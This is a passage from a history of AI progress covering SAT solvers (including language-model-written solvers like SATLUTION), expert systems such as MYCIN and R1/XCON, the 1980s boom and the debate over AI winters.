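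The old programs were hard to find or run. The source code of one solver, siege, seems to be lost, and only ready-to-run copies survive. Another, BerkMin, did not run on any modern system. The problems also had to suit both old and new solvers and computers. The oldest collection was too easy. The modern solver Glucose solved nearly every problem in it in under a second, apart from some large parity problems of a kind that GRASP had also failed to solve in 1996. Many recent competition problems were too big for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues chose 200 problems from competitions up to 2013 and allowed 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each.

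| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (a version of Chaff) | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, Team SW solved 94 problems and Team HW 80. If a problem counts as solved when any team member solved it, the teams tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware, but they warn that other solvers or problems might give a different result.

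Replacing both the solvers and the computer produced a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. Replacing only the computer added 27 and replacing only the solvers added 41, for an expected total of 121, but replacing both gave 191. Much of the improvement therefore can't be credited to either change alone. The newer solvers gained far more from the faster computer than the older ones did, perhaps partly because their developers had tuned them for modern hardware.

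Developers had widely used this problem set for tuning, which could have helped a solver from 2019 but not one from 2003. The memory limit left most of the new computer's 128 gigabytes idle, and none of the solvers could use more than one processor at a time. Extra processors may not have changed much, however. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that in the 2026 SAT Competition, the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem. The second run solved only one more problem, with five times as much total processor time available.

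All six solvers in the table learn clauses, so the main contest, which compared two decades of solver refinement with two decades of hardware improvement, didn't measure the effect of clause learning itself. To measure it, Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98. Only the clause-learning solver did better on the new computer. Clause learning doesn't account for the whole gap between 4 and 98, though, because simplifying the problems beforehand raised the backtracking solver's score on the new computer to 45.

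The same experiments suggest that refining an existing method can improve results as abruptly as introducing a new one. On the 2019 computer, satz, a 1998 solver without clause learning, solved 9 problems, and GRASP, which uses it, solved 76. A 2004 version of siege solved 93, and MiniSat, from 2008, solved 178. The gain from siege to MiniSat was larger than the gain from satz to GRASP, even though siege and MiniSat both used clause learning. During that period, developers were adding better preprocessing and changing how solvers restart and delete clauses. Some of the gain may come from the choice of problems, since the set was built around what solvers could manage in about 2009 to 2012. The set has only 200 problems, so scores could not rise much further after MiniSat.

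According to Biere (2023), who develops solvers himself, the pioneers Sakallah and Marques-Silva claimed that there had been no major breakthrough in solver performance for almost two decades. In reply, Biere reran 25 competition winners from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware and concluded that solvers keep getting faster. Both claims may be right, since steady gains can add up to a large improvement without any one of them being a breakthrough.

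### Solvers rewritten by language models

Developers have recently begun to use language models for some of this refinement. At first, the models changed only selected parts of a solver. In *AutoSAT*, they wrote new heuristics, and the resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems and the much stronger Kissat on 4. Sheng and Huang (2025), in *SolSearch*, report an 11 per cent better PAR-2 score for Z3, a widely used solver. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit.

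Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further by letting language models edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one model planned changes and another wrote the code. The system checked the new solver's answers, including its proofs that a problem had no solution, and timed it on the competition's 400 problems. A full timing run took about an hour on 800 computers in parallel.

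After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tried the best versions on the 2025 competition problems, which the system had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. In the same tests, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists official scores of 327 and 321 for those two, but on different hardware. A lead of 13 problems is respectable when the official scores for first and second place were 6 apart, but it is much smaller than the difference between Knuth's two solvers.

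Yu and colleagues' claim that this was a victory over human-designed solvers is doubtful, because *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB also used language models. SATLUTION was also less autonomous than its description suggests, because Yu and colleagues wrote the testing software and the initial rules about correctness and sound programming. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 failed and 8 produced much slower solvers.

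Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the system could combine the strengths of its five starting solvers, and slowed after that. The changes included new ways of choosing which clauses to learn and more compact storage for the watched statements. These refine ideas from GRASP and Chaff. Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because they depend on each other too much to test separately.

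For 2026, the SAT Competition's organisers moved AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into sub-tracks with their own awards and made them ineligible for the regular prizes, according to *Competition Tracks*.

Agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, have also written solvers from scratch for a related problem, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). In SMT, the statements can be about numbers or other objects, as in "x + y < 5". *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver with no human-written code that handled nearly as many problems as the established solvers Z3 and cvc5, although only for one kind of statement. Getting the solver to produce proofs that a separate program could check took considerable human guidance.

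By September 2026, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) had reported that a solver written by an AI agent in about a month beat the winner of that year's SMT competition on problems in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The rival ran with its default settings, while the researchers had also studied automatic tuning for their own solver. More seriously, they acknowledge that the language model may have seen the code of existing solvers during training, so its success may be partly due to copying.

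## Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Resolution provers and SAT solvers apply the same procedure whatever their clauses are about. From the late 1960s, other researchers instead filled their programs with facts about a single subject. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules drawn from human specialists. The first ones came from university laboratories. In the 1980s, expert systems brought AI into business and attracted start-ups, large companies and a great deal of government money.

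### How an expert system works

A typical expert system has three parts. The first is a set of rules, called production rules, of the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". The second is a working memory that holds the facts of the current case. The third is an inference engine that compares the rules with these facts and applies the rules that match.

Here are three rules for a car that won't start:

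1. If the starter is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace the battery.
3. If the starter turns normally and the fuel gauge reads empty, then add fuel.

Forward chaining begins with the data. Suppose the working memory contains three facts: the starter is silent, the headlights are dim, and the battery is six years old. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to the working memory. Now rule 2 matches as well, so the program adds "replace the battery". It then stops because no rule can add anything new.

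Backward chaining begins with a hypothesis, such as "replace the battery", and looks for a rule that concludes it. Rule 2 does, but it requires a flat battery, so the program looks for a rule that concludes the battery is flat and finds rule 1. No rule draws conclusions about the starter or the headlights, so the program asks the user about them, and then about the battery's age. It never mentions the fuel gauge, which is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Prolog works backward from a question in much the same way.

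Forward chaining suits tasks where all the data are available at the start and many results are possible, while backward chaining suits diagnosis, where each question takes someone's time. With either method, the program can list the rules it used, so a user can check the reasoning and a programmer can find the rule that caused a mistake.

### Certainty factors

Medical rules have exceptions. The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended drugs for serious infections, therefore gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When two rules both supported a conclusion, MYCIN combined their positive factors as follows:

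combined factor = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports a streptococcal infection with a factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total cannot exceed 1.

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, but two medical rules are often not independent. If both rules in the example rely on the same laboratory result, MYCIN counts that result twice, and 0.8 is too high. The factors were also a matter of judgement. *Between the Booms*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes the confidence estimates of expert systems as coming from "arbitrarily assigned rules". By the mid-1980s,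 Judea Pearl was developing an alternative based on probability theory.

### Feigenbaum's thesis and DENDRAL

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist most closely associated with expert systems, argued that a program's power comes much more from knowledge of its subject than from its reasoning method. Such knowledge offered a way around the combinatorial explosion. If a search has ten options at every step and a specialist's rule can eliminate nine of them, only one path is left to search.

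Feigenbaum's first system, DENDRAL, worked on a problem of this kind. A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each element in a molecule but doesn't show how the atoms are connected. The formula C10H22 fits 75 structures, and C20H42 fits 366,319. To find the right one, chemists use a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the fragments. They know which groups of atoms tend to produce which fragments, so they can ignore most of the possible structures. Feigenbaum and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg designed DENDRAL to propose a structure from the formula and the spectrometer's measurements.

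Lighthill had criticized AI because its successful programs depended on knowledge of this kind, which people had to supply. Feigenbaum concluded instead that AI researchers should collect more of it. By 1983, a leading textbook listed the need for knowledge among the few firm results of the field's first 20 years, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Collecting the knowledge became the job of a "knowledge engineer", who interviewed specialists, wrote rules, tried them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules behind it, and went back to the specialists for a correction. Feigenbaum claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly competent professional. His group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the inference engine. The result, EMYCIN, was a "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own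 subject.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

MYCIN's developers first covered blood infections and then added meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before a laboratory has identified the cause. They need drugs that work against all the likely organisms, but each extra drug brings side effects. An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, because it wasn't blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

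*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that some came from a computer program.

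| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
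| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65 per cent partly reflects disagreement among the judges, so it does not mean that the program was wrong in a third of cases. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors had covered every treatable cause, but mostly by giving several drugs at once. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

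The experiment gives good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as the Stanford specialists, but not that it was better. It led the best-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases. The reported statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well, which the student's low score helps to explain. Several of those who ran the study had also worked on MYCIN, though the blinding should have prevented them from influencing the judges.

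MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation before doctors relied on it. After the blinded test, Yu and colleagues still listed its cost, its legal implications, its effect on patients and its acceptability to doctors as open questions, none of which better rules alone could settle. MYCIN was also inconvenient. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* opens with instructions for the doctor to type an answer to each question and press the return key. To get advice on a few kinds of infection, a hospital would have needed a computer, doctors with time to answer the questions, and someone to keep the rules up to date.

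### R1 at Digital

The commercial breakthrough came at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. Staff had to correct these orders and draw diagrams showing where each component went. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed each time.

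*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a successful program called R1, which Digital later called XCON. He began work on it in December 1978. R1 configured the VAX-11/780 computer, for which Digital supported about 400 components, and a typical order involved about 90 of them. R1 chained forward. Its working memory held the order and the partly finished configuration, and each rule described a situation and what to do in it. For example, one rule applied when R1 had chosen a module that connects terminals and found enough free slots for it, but had not yet assigned it any panel space. R1 then checked the panel space. If several rules matched, R1 generally preferred the most specific one.

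Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three ways to continue at each. If every combination were possible, there would be about 10^477 sequences. With enough rules to decide what should come next, R1 put each component in its proper place the first time. McDermott had expected it to propose partial configurations, test them, and abandon the bad ones.

This is one of the clearest examples for Feigenbaum's thesis, but it depended on the task. R1 could place components without backtracking if it handled them in the right order, and the experts' knowledge was enough to find that order. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for proving theorems. McDermott also considered himself lucky to have started with the VAX. Digital's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components and less clear constraints, and he thought R1 would probably have failed if he had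 started with them.

Digital's account comes from *R1 And Beyond* (1984) by Polit, one of the company's AI specialists. The figures for 1986 come from *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Middlesex University's course notes on R1.

| Date | Rules | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | configured simple orders correctly |
| September 1979 | about 750 | made 12 mistakes on 50 orders in a test that autumn |
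| June 1980 | about 500 | problem reports on about 40% of orders from May to December |
| December 1980 | about 850 | in use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | configured all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1986 | not stated | 80,000 orders processed, with 95–98% accuracy |

The number of rules is a poor guide to R1's ability. In early 1980, McDermott and his colleagues rewrote the program in an improved rule language and removed redundant rules, which cut the number by a third while R1's abilities grew slightly. The growth from 250 to 750 rules is more informative, because the first 250 covered the basic task and the other 500 handled special situations.

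In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked R1's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. R1 therefore got at least 76 per cent of the orders right, just above the 75 per cent that McDermott had promised. The experts were impressed, because most of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers didn't work out at all. Digital then expected R1 to handle at least 90 per cent of orders correctly, and the problem reports of 1980 were a disappointment.

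Those reports fell fairly evenly into five groups. Three concerned errors by R1 (wrong rules, missing rules and wrong component descriptions), and two concerned errors by people (mistakes in the data they typed in and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem). If each report described one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders, and wrong descriptions another 8 per cent. About a fifth of orders were also incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. But the plants preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest, so McDermott and two Digital employees had to change the program.

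The best-known claim about R1 concerns how much money it saved. The Middlesex notes give $25 million a year by 1986, without a calculation or a source. Communications of the ACM attributes a larger figure, more than $40 million a year, to Digital, but that figure also covers a related system. Neither figure is an independent estimate, and it is unclear whether either accounts for the cost of the staff who maintained the rules.

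Digital also had reasons to advertise its success. Its computers had been the standard machines in AI laboratories during the 1970s, and R1 gave it a reputation as a leader in applying AI. By 1984 its AI organisation included a marketing group. Still, the smaller figure of $25 million a year is plausible. If R1 processed 80,000 orders in about six and a half years, that is roughly $2,000 per order, or less if the number of orders was rising. Fewer missing parts and faster assembly could easily be worth that much on a machine with 90 components.

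### Start-ups, Lisp machines and corporate laboratories

Expert-system companies could point customers to R1's success. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a study of AI start-ups, reports that American military funding for AI began to decline in the late 1970s and that researchers looked to industry to continue their work. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and McDermott founded the Carnegie Group. Peter Hart, who started his own company in 1983, later recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

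Some of these companies sold shells, and others built complete systems for banks, insurers or oil companies. A separate group of companies made hardware. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp.

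Large companies set up their own AI groups. At Digital, interest in AI spread widely around 1982, and several departments were soon competing for a handful of trained people. Digital started its own training programme, in which employees took a fourteen-week course and then spent nine months as apprentices at a university or in one of the company's AI groups. Digital wanted people who could support expert systems, because it had learned from R1 how much work that took.

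It is hard to say how large the market was. At a 2018 meeting, after hearing the founders of several companies describe what had happened to them, the historian Thomas Haigh remarked that most of the companies seemed to have had real customers and to have reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million (transcript in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). If this holds for the four software companies that Phillips treats as the leading group (Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Inference and Teknowledge), together they took in between $40 million and $120 million a year at their height. That excludes hardware, smaller software companies and customers' spending on their own staff, so the whole market must have been larger.

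Revenue was also a misleading measure of demand. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company took in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters who wanted to see what the technology could do. He thought federal money had given the first companies a badly distorted idea of their market.

### The national programmes

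Much of the government money was a response to Japan. In 1979, Japanese officials and researchers began planning the country's high-technology work for the next decade. Their planning led to the Fifth Generation project, which Phillips dates from 1981. In it, government, industry and universities worked together to make AI practical by 1992, with computers that people could use in ordinary language. Phillips cites one author who traced the project to the Japanese writing system, which Western computers handled badly.

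Feigenbaum did more than anyone to make Americans worry about this project. In *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted a national plan, which he compared to the space shuttle programme. He had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain from such a plan. Phillips considers the book deliberately frightening and notes that the fears proved unfounded, but it helped bring money into AI research.

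The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. It promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as one of the test cases. DARPA assumed that expert systems, computer vision and language understanding were already good enough for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware, so it also paid for work on chips and parallel computers. R1 was some evidence that expert systems were ready, but only for a task with well-defined parts and clear constraints, and it was no evidence that computer vision was ready.

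Britain's Alvey Programme also started in 1983, about ten years after the Lighthill report. It combined public and industrial money, and aimed to develop intelligent systems and educate the market for them. Its research areas included knowledge-based systems, chip design, software engineering and speech. Europe set up its own research programme, ESPRIT. None of these programmes fulfilled the hopes people had for AI.

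The most ambitious American project, Cyc, came from an industrial consortium formed to meet the Japanese challenge. Doug Lenat wanted to give the program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing down this initial knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc took Feigenbaum's thesis much further than R1 had, because everyday knowledge has no clear boundary.

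### Whether the method or its adoption jumped

Digital's experience is the best evidence that the method itself was a sudden advance. After several conventional programs had failed, McDermott brought R1 into regular use with less than one person-year of work on the rules. A Maxa Press report of the time concluded more generally that expert systems let companies computerise "previously unprogrammable" tasks. But nobody recorded how many orders the failed programs could configure, so there is no earlier trend against which to measure R1's advance in years of progress.

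The comparison with conventional software also makes the technique look newer than it was. DENDRAL dates from the 1960s, and MYCIN was already giving advice from production rules by 1976. McDermott wrote that configuring the VAX did not push the existing techniques very hard. He contributed a well-chosen task and a large body of knowledge about it. R1 therefore looks more like a program that crossed a threshold of usefulness than a new technique. Digital had no use for a program that handled only simple orders, but it could depend on one that handled most orders.

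Adoption changed more abruptly. Corporate interest spread around 1982, and the first of the two Communications of the ACM columns dates the peak in AI conference attendance to 1986. The Japanese project, Digital's success and heavy press coverage fit this timing much better than any major advance in rule-based reasoning does. Public attention also favoured the successes. When Feigenbaum and two co-authors published a collection of them in 1988, one reviewer in a Maxa Press publication called it useful ammunition for companies, while another found it "disappointing stuff".

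Feigenbaum's thesis is a reason not to expect a general jump. If a program's power lies in its knowledge of one subject, success with meningitis does not help with configuring computers. A shell such as EMYCIN removed the need to write a new inference engine, but the knowledge engineer still had to start the interviews from the beginning. Even within Digital, extending R1 from the VAX-11/780 to the similar VAX-11/750 required changing its rules, because the two computers had different constraints.

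## The decline of expert systems and the dispute over "AI winters"

The expert-systems boom lasted only a few years. From 1987, several companies that sold expert-system tools closed, DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle project, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. Most histories call this the second AI winter. But businesses kept buying and using expert systems during the first years of the slump, which makes its causes less obvious.

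### A warning in 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel on the "dark ages" of AI. According to the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he said that experienced researchers feared expectations were too high. He then described a worst case for five years later, in which DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

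Some people, he added, called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. He didn't think this outcome or a milder version was very likely. Popular accounts often credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, although only Schank was on the panel.

Schank worried most about big business. Companies such as Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them, and many recruits had done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department.

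John McDermott, who had built R1, disagreed. He thought customers with inflated hopes would become better informed, as long as a reasonable number of systems proved useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, McDermott named several but admitted he didn't know how the companies were using them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shake-out among hardware and expert-system companies, but he was too optimistic in thinking government funding would probably increase.

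### The market and the national programmes after 1987

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, from a trade newsletter (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), reported that several tool vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, when the Lisp companies realised how few customers wanted their products. Lisp workstations still made up about a fifth of the hardware in use for expert systems, but their owners had bought most of them before 1989. Symbolics, one of the two companies from MIT that made these machines, eventually went bankrupt, according to *Belief Propagation* (A History of AI).

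Sales of software for building expert systems were still rising, although more slowly than the newsletter had forecast:

| American sales | 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools, mostly $5,000–8,000 each | 3,500 units, $23.5 million | 7,000 units | 4,500 units, $30 million |
| Mainframe tools | 175 units, $11 million | 400 units, $25 million | 237 units, $22 million |

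These figures are rough because many vendors were reluctant to cooperate and the newsletter's staff adjusted the numbers until they seemed consistent. The first forecast also started from an estimate of 4,500 units for 1988, which the staff later cut to 3,500. Even so, combined income from the two categories rose by about half in 1989. Much of the new business went to companies such as Aion, whose tool ran on both mainframes and personal computers. Cutter Information Corp. expected sales to improve further in 1991 and 1992. It had subscribers who wanted good news, but that gave it no reason to exaggerate the errors in its own forecasts.

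Government programmes were cut sooner. According to Thomas Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, DARPA's self-driving vehicle project ended in late 1987. Speech recognition had progressed well under the Strategic Computing Initiative, but other parts of the initiative had disappointed, and there were general budget cuts as well. DARPA's leaders turned to high-performance numerical computing instead. The vehicle research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a basis for later self-driving cars.

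The Fifth Generation project fell far short of its goal of building, by 1992, computers that people could use in ordinary language. Even dictation, which requires a computer to recognise words but not understand them, did not work well for continuous speech on personal computers until the end of the 1990s.

Haigh writes that the catastrophe that the 1984 panel predicted was taking place "just as described" by the end of the decade, which slightly overstates the match. The vehicle, the Japanese project and the renaming of research did fit, but some start-ups survived, and Texas Instruments was still selling Lisp hardware in 1989.

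### Collecting and maintaining the rules

An expert system needs specialists to state the rules they use, which they often found hard to do. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, look back at eight systems they had helped develop at Nokia, starting between 1986 and 1990. One, RFT, was meant to pass on experienced radio engineers' design rules to less experienced colleagues. The developers built a prototype fairly easily, but collecting the rules and keeping them up to date was extremely difficult.

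MATIAS, another of the systems, helps to separate these two problems. It assessed farm loan applications at a Finnish bank, and most of the knowledge it needed already existed in written policies and regulations, so the developers had much less to extract from specialists. But they still needed a few thousand rules, which were hard to check and maintain, and easier interviews would not have solved that problem.

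Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. For example, none of the three rules for a car that won't start covers a silent starter with bright headlights, so the program would suggest nothing, while a mechanic would probably suspect the starter itself. Nokia's CabCon, which designed cables, had this problem on a larger scale. Customers needed more kinds of cable than its rules could produce, and engineers found its designs clumsy to correct by hand. Brittleness helps explain why systems like CabCon never got beyond limited use, but it doesn't explain well why systems that worked declined.

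XCON, as Digital called R1, worked well within its narrow field, but the field kept changing as Digital introduced new products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was rewriting it in RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier.

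By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. A History of AI assigns all 59 to XCON, which probably overstates how much maintenance that one program needed. Even if each employee cost $150,000 a year, a high guess for the time, the total would be under $9 million. The lower estimate of XCON's yearly savings was nearly three times as much. If the actual savings were even half that estimate, maintenance did not make expert systems unprofitable for Digital.

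Haigh argues that few other companies could afford such a team, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of university and industrial laboratories, and start-ups sold both to businesses, but databases became standard equipment and made companies such as Oracle rich. Haigh thinks expert-system software didn't match that success because most customers struggled to build the skills to use it.

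Databases need specialists too, but a database administrator can take the same skills from a bank to a shipping company, while a knowledge engineer, as Feigenbaum's thesis implies, has to start again with each new subject. This is the most convincing explanation for why expert systems did not spread more widely.

### What Gill found in 1992

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence on what happened to individual systems. Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

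Gill found that the systems had generally fallen out of use because users didn't accept them, developers left, companies handled the change from development to maintenance badly, or priorities shifted, rather than because of technical performance or cost. For example, Nokia staff used DXCON, a useful system for configuring telephone exchanges, for several hundred deliveries. Nokia retired it when its business in fixed telephone exchanges declined.

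The loss of about two thirds of the systems in five years is hard to judge without a similar survey of ordinary business software, which companies also replace. The catalogue listed systems that people had heard about, so it leaves out failures that never reached the market or the press. Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate, because losing a system's developers causes much more trouble if half the rules change every year than if they never change.

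Other surveys differ on how widely companies used expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found reports of 440 systems in use, and 97 per cent of the papers describing them dated from 1986 or later. Such papers can't show how long the systems lasted, and their authors had little reason to write about failures. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed organisations in Britain and found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles.

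### Cheaper computers and inflated forecasts

Cheap workstations from companies such as Sun undercut the Lisp machines. That explains what happened to Symbolics, but cheaper hardware should have helped expert systems. Nokia moved three of its eight systems from Lisp to the more common C and C++. Nurminen and colleagues say the cost of Lisp workstations was one reason RFT never reached many users. At the low end of the market, a $249 program called VP-Expert had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, many of them to schools.

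The forecasts were too high. Gill mentions a predicted market of $4 billion that turned out to be about a tenth of that size. INPUT (1985), a market-research firm, was certain that people would first overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, a pattern that the mathematician Ada Lovelace had noticed in reactions to new inventions in the nineteenth century. But INPUT listed database systems among the technologies going through the same cycle, and database systems recovered. Inflated forecasts may explain why investors left so abruptly, but not why expert systems failed to recover as databases did.

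### Cyc and the case for more knowledge

If expert systems were brittle because they had too little knowledge, the obvious remedy was to add more. Doug Lenat's Cyc project was the most determined attempt to do so, with a planned 2,000 person-years of writing down everyday facts.

Lenat hoped that the program would then learn the rest by reading, but it did not. Communications of the ACM suggests that this was partly because a single consistent knowledge base is impossible to build. In 1994, a private company took over the project from the industrial consortium that had started it, and Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules. That is nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987, although a rule in one system may contain much less than a rule in the other.

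A defender could reply that Cyc never had enough people. Haigh says that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures are large for one project and may describe the whole consortium. If 400 people worked on Cyc, they reached 2,000 person-years in five years, while 40 people would have needed fifty years.

The size of the knowledge base still makes this defence hard to accept. Lenat expected Cyc to need fewer human authors once it could read for itself, and some sign of this should have appeared long before it reached 30 million rules. Cyc's failure does not refute Feigenbaum's narrower claim, though. A few hundred or a few thousand rules were enough for some well-defined tasks, and the company still finds customers for Cyc.

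### Haigh's case against the first winter

The usual account has two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 to 1993. The Lighthill report supposedly caused the first by ending most British support for AI and making funders in other countries more sceptical. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field was growing throughout the first period.

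Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its annual growth rate rose slightly, from about 19 to 23 per cent, in the years that were supposedly the worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also used Google's database of digitised books, in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s.

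Haigh doubts that Lighthill caused an international collapse in funding, because American policy was changing for other reasons. In 1973, Congress barred ARPA, as DARPA was then called, from paying for research with no direct relevance to military needs. Haigh accepts that a few leading laboratories may have suffered. TWiT, a podcast network on which he discussed his research, describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. People from these universities wrote many of the memoirs, which may be why their troubles came to be seen as the whole field's.

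This argument is weakest on funding, because joining a society costs little and membership can triple while research budgets shrink. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. A cut at those two universities could have reduced total spending even if dozens of smaller groups were expanding. Haigh gives no series of research budgets to settle the question. The count of phrases in books is also ambiguous because it includes books by AI's critics.

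Computer science was growing quickly too. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. If that alone explained the growth of an AI group, the ACM should have grown just as fast, and it didn't. Haigh's evidence rules out a general loss of interest in AI during the 1970s, but not a fall in funding in Britain and at the leading American laboratories.

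Haigh accepts that there was a second winter and thinks it lasted two decades. By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) reports that the AAAI was still worried about a winter in 1993–95. Haigh also points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. This is weaker evidence, because such awards come many years after the work. Feigenbaum received his in 1994, well after the boom had ended.

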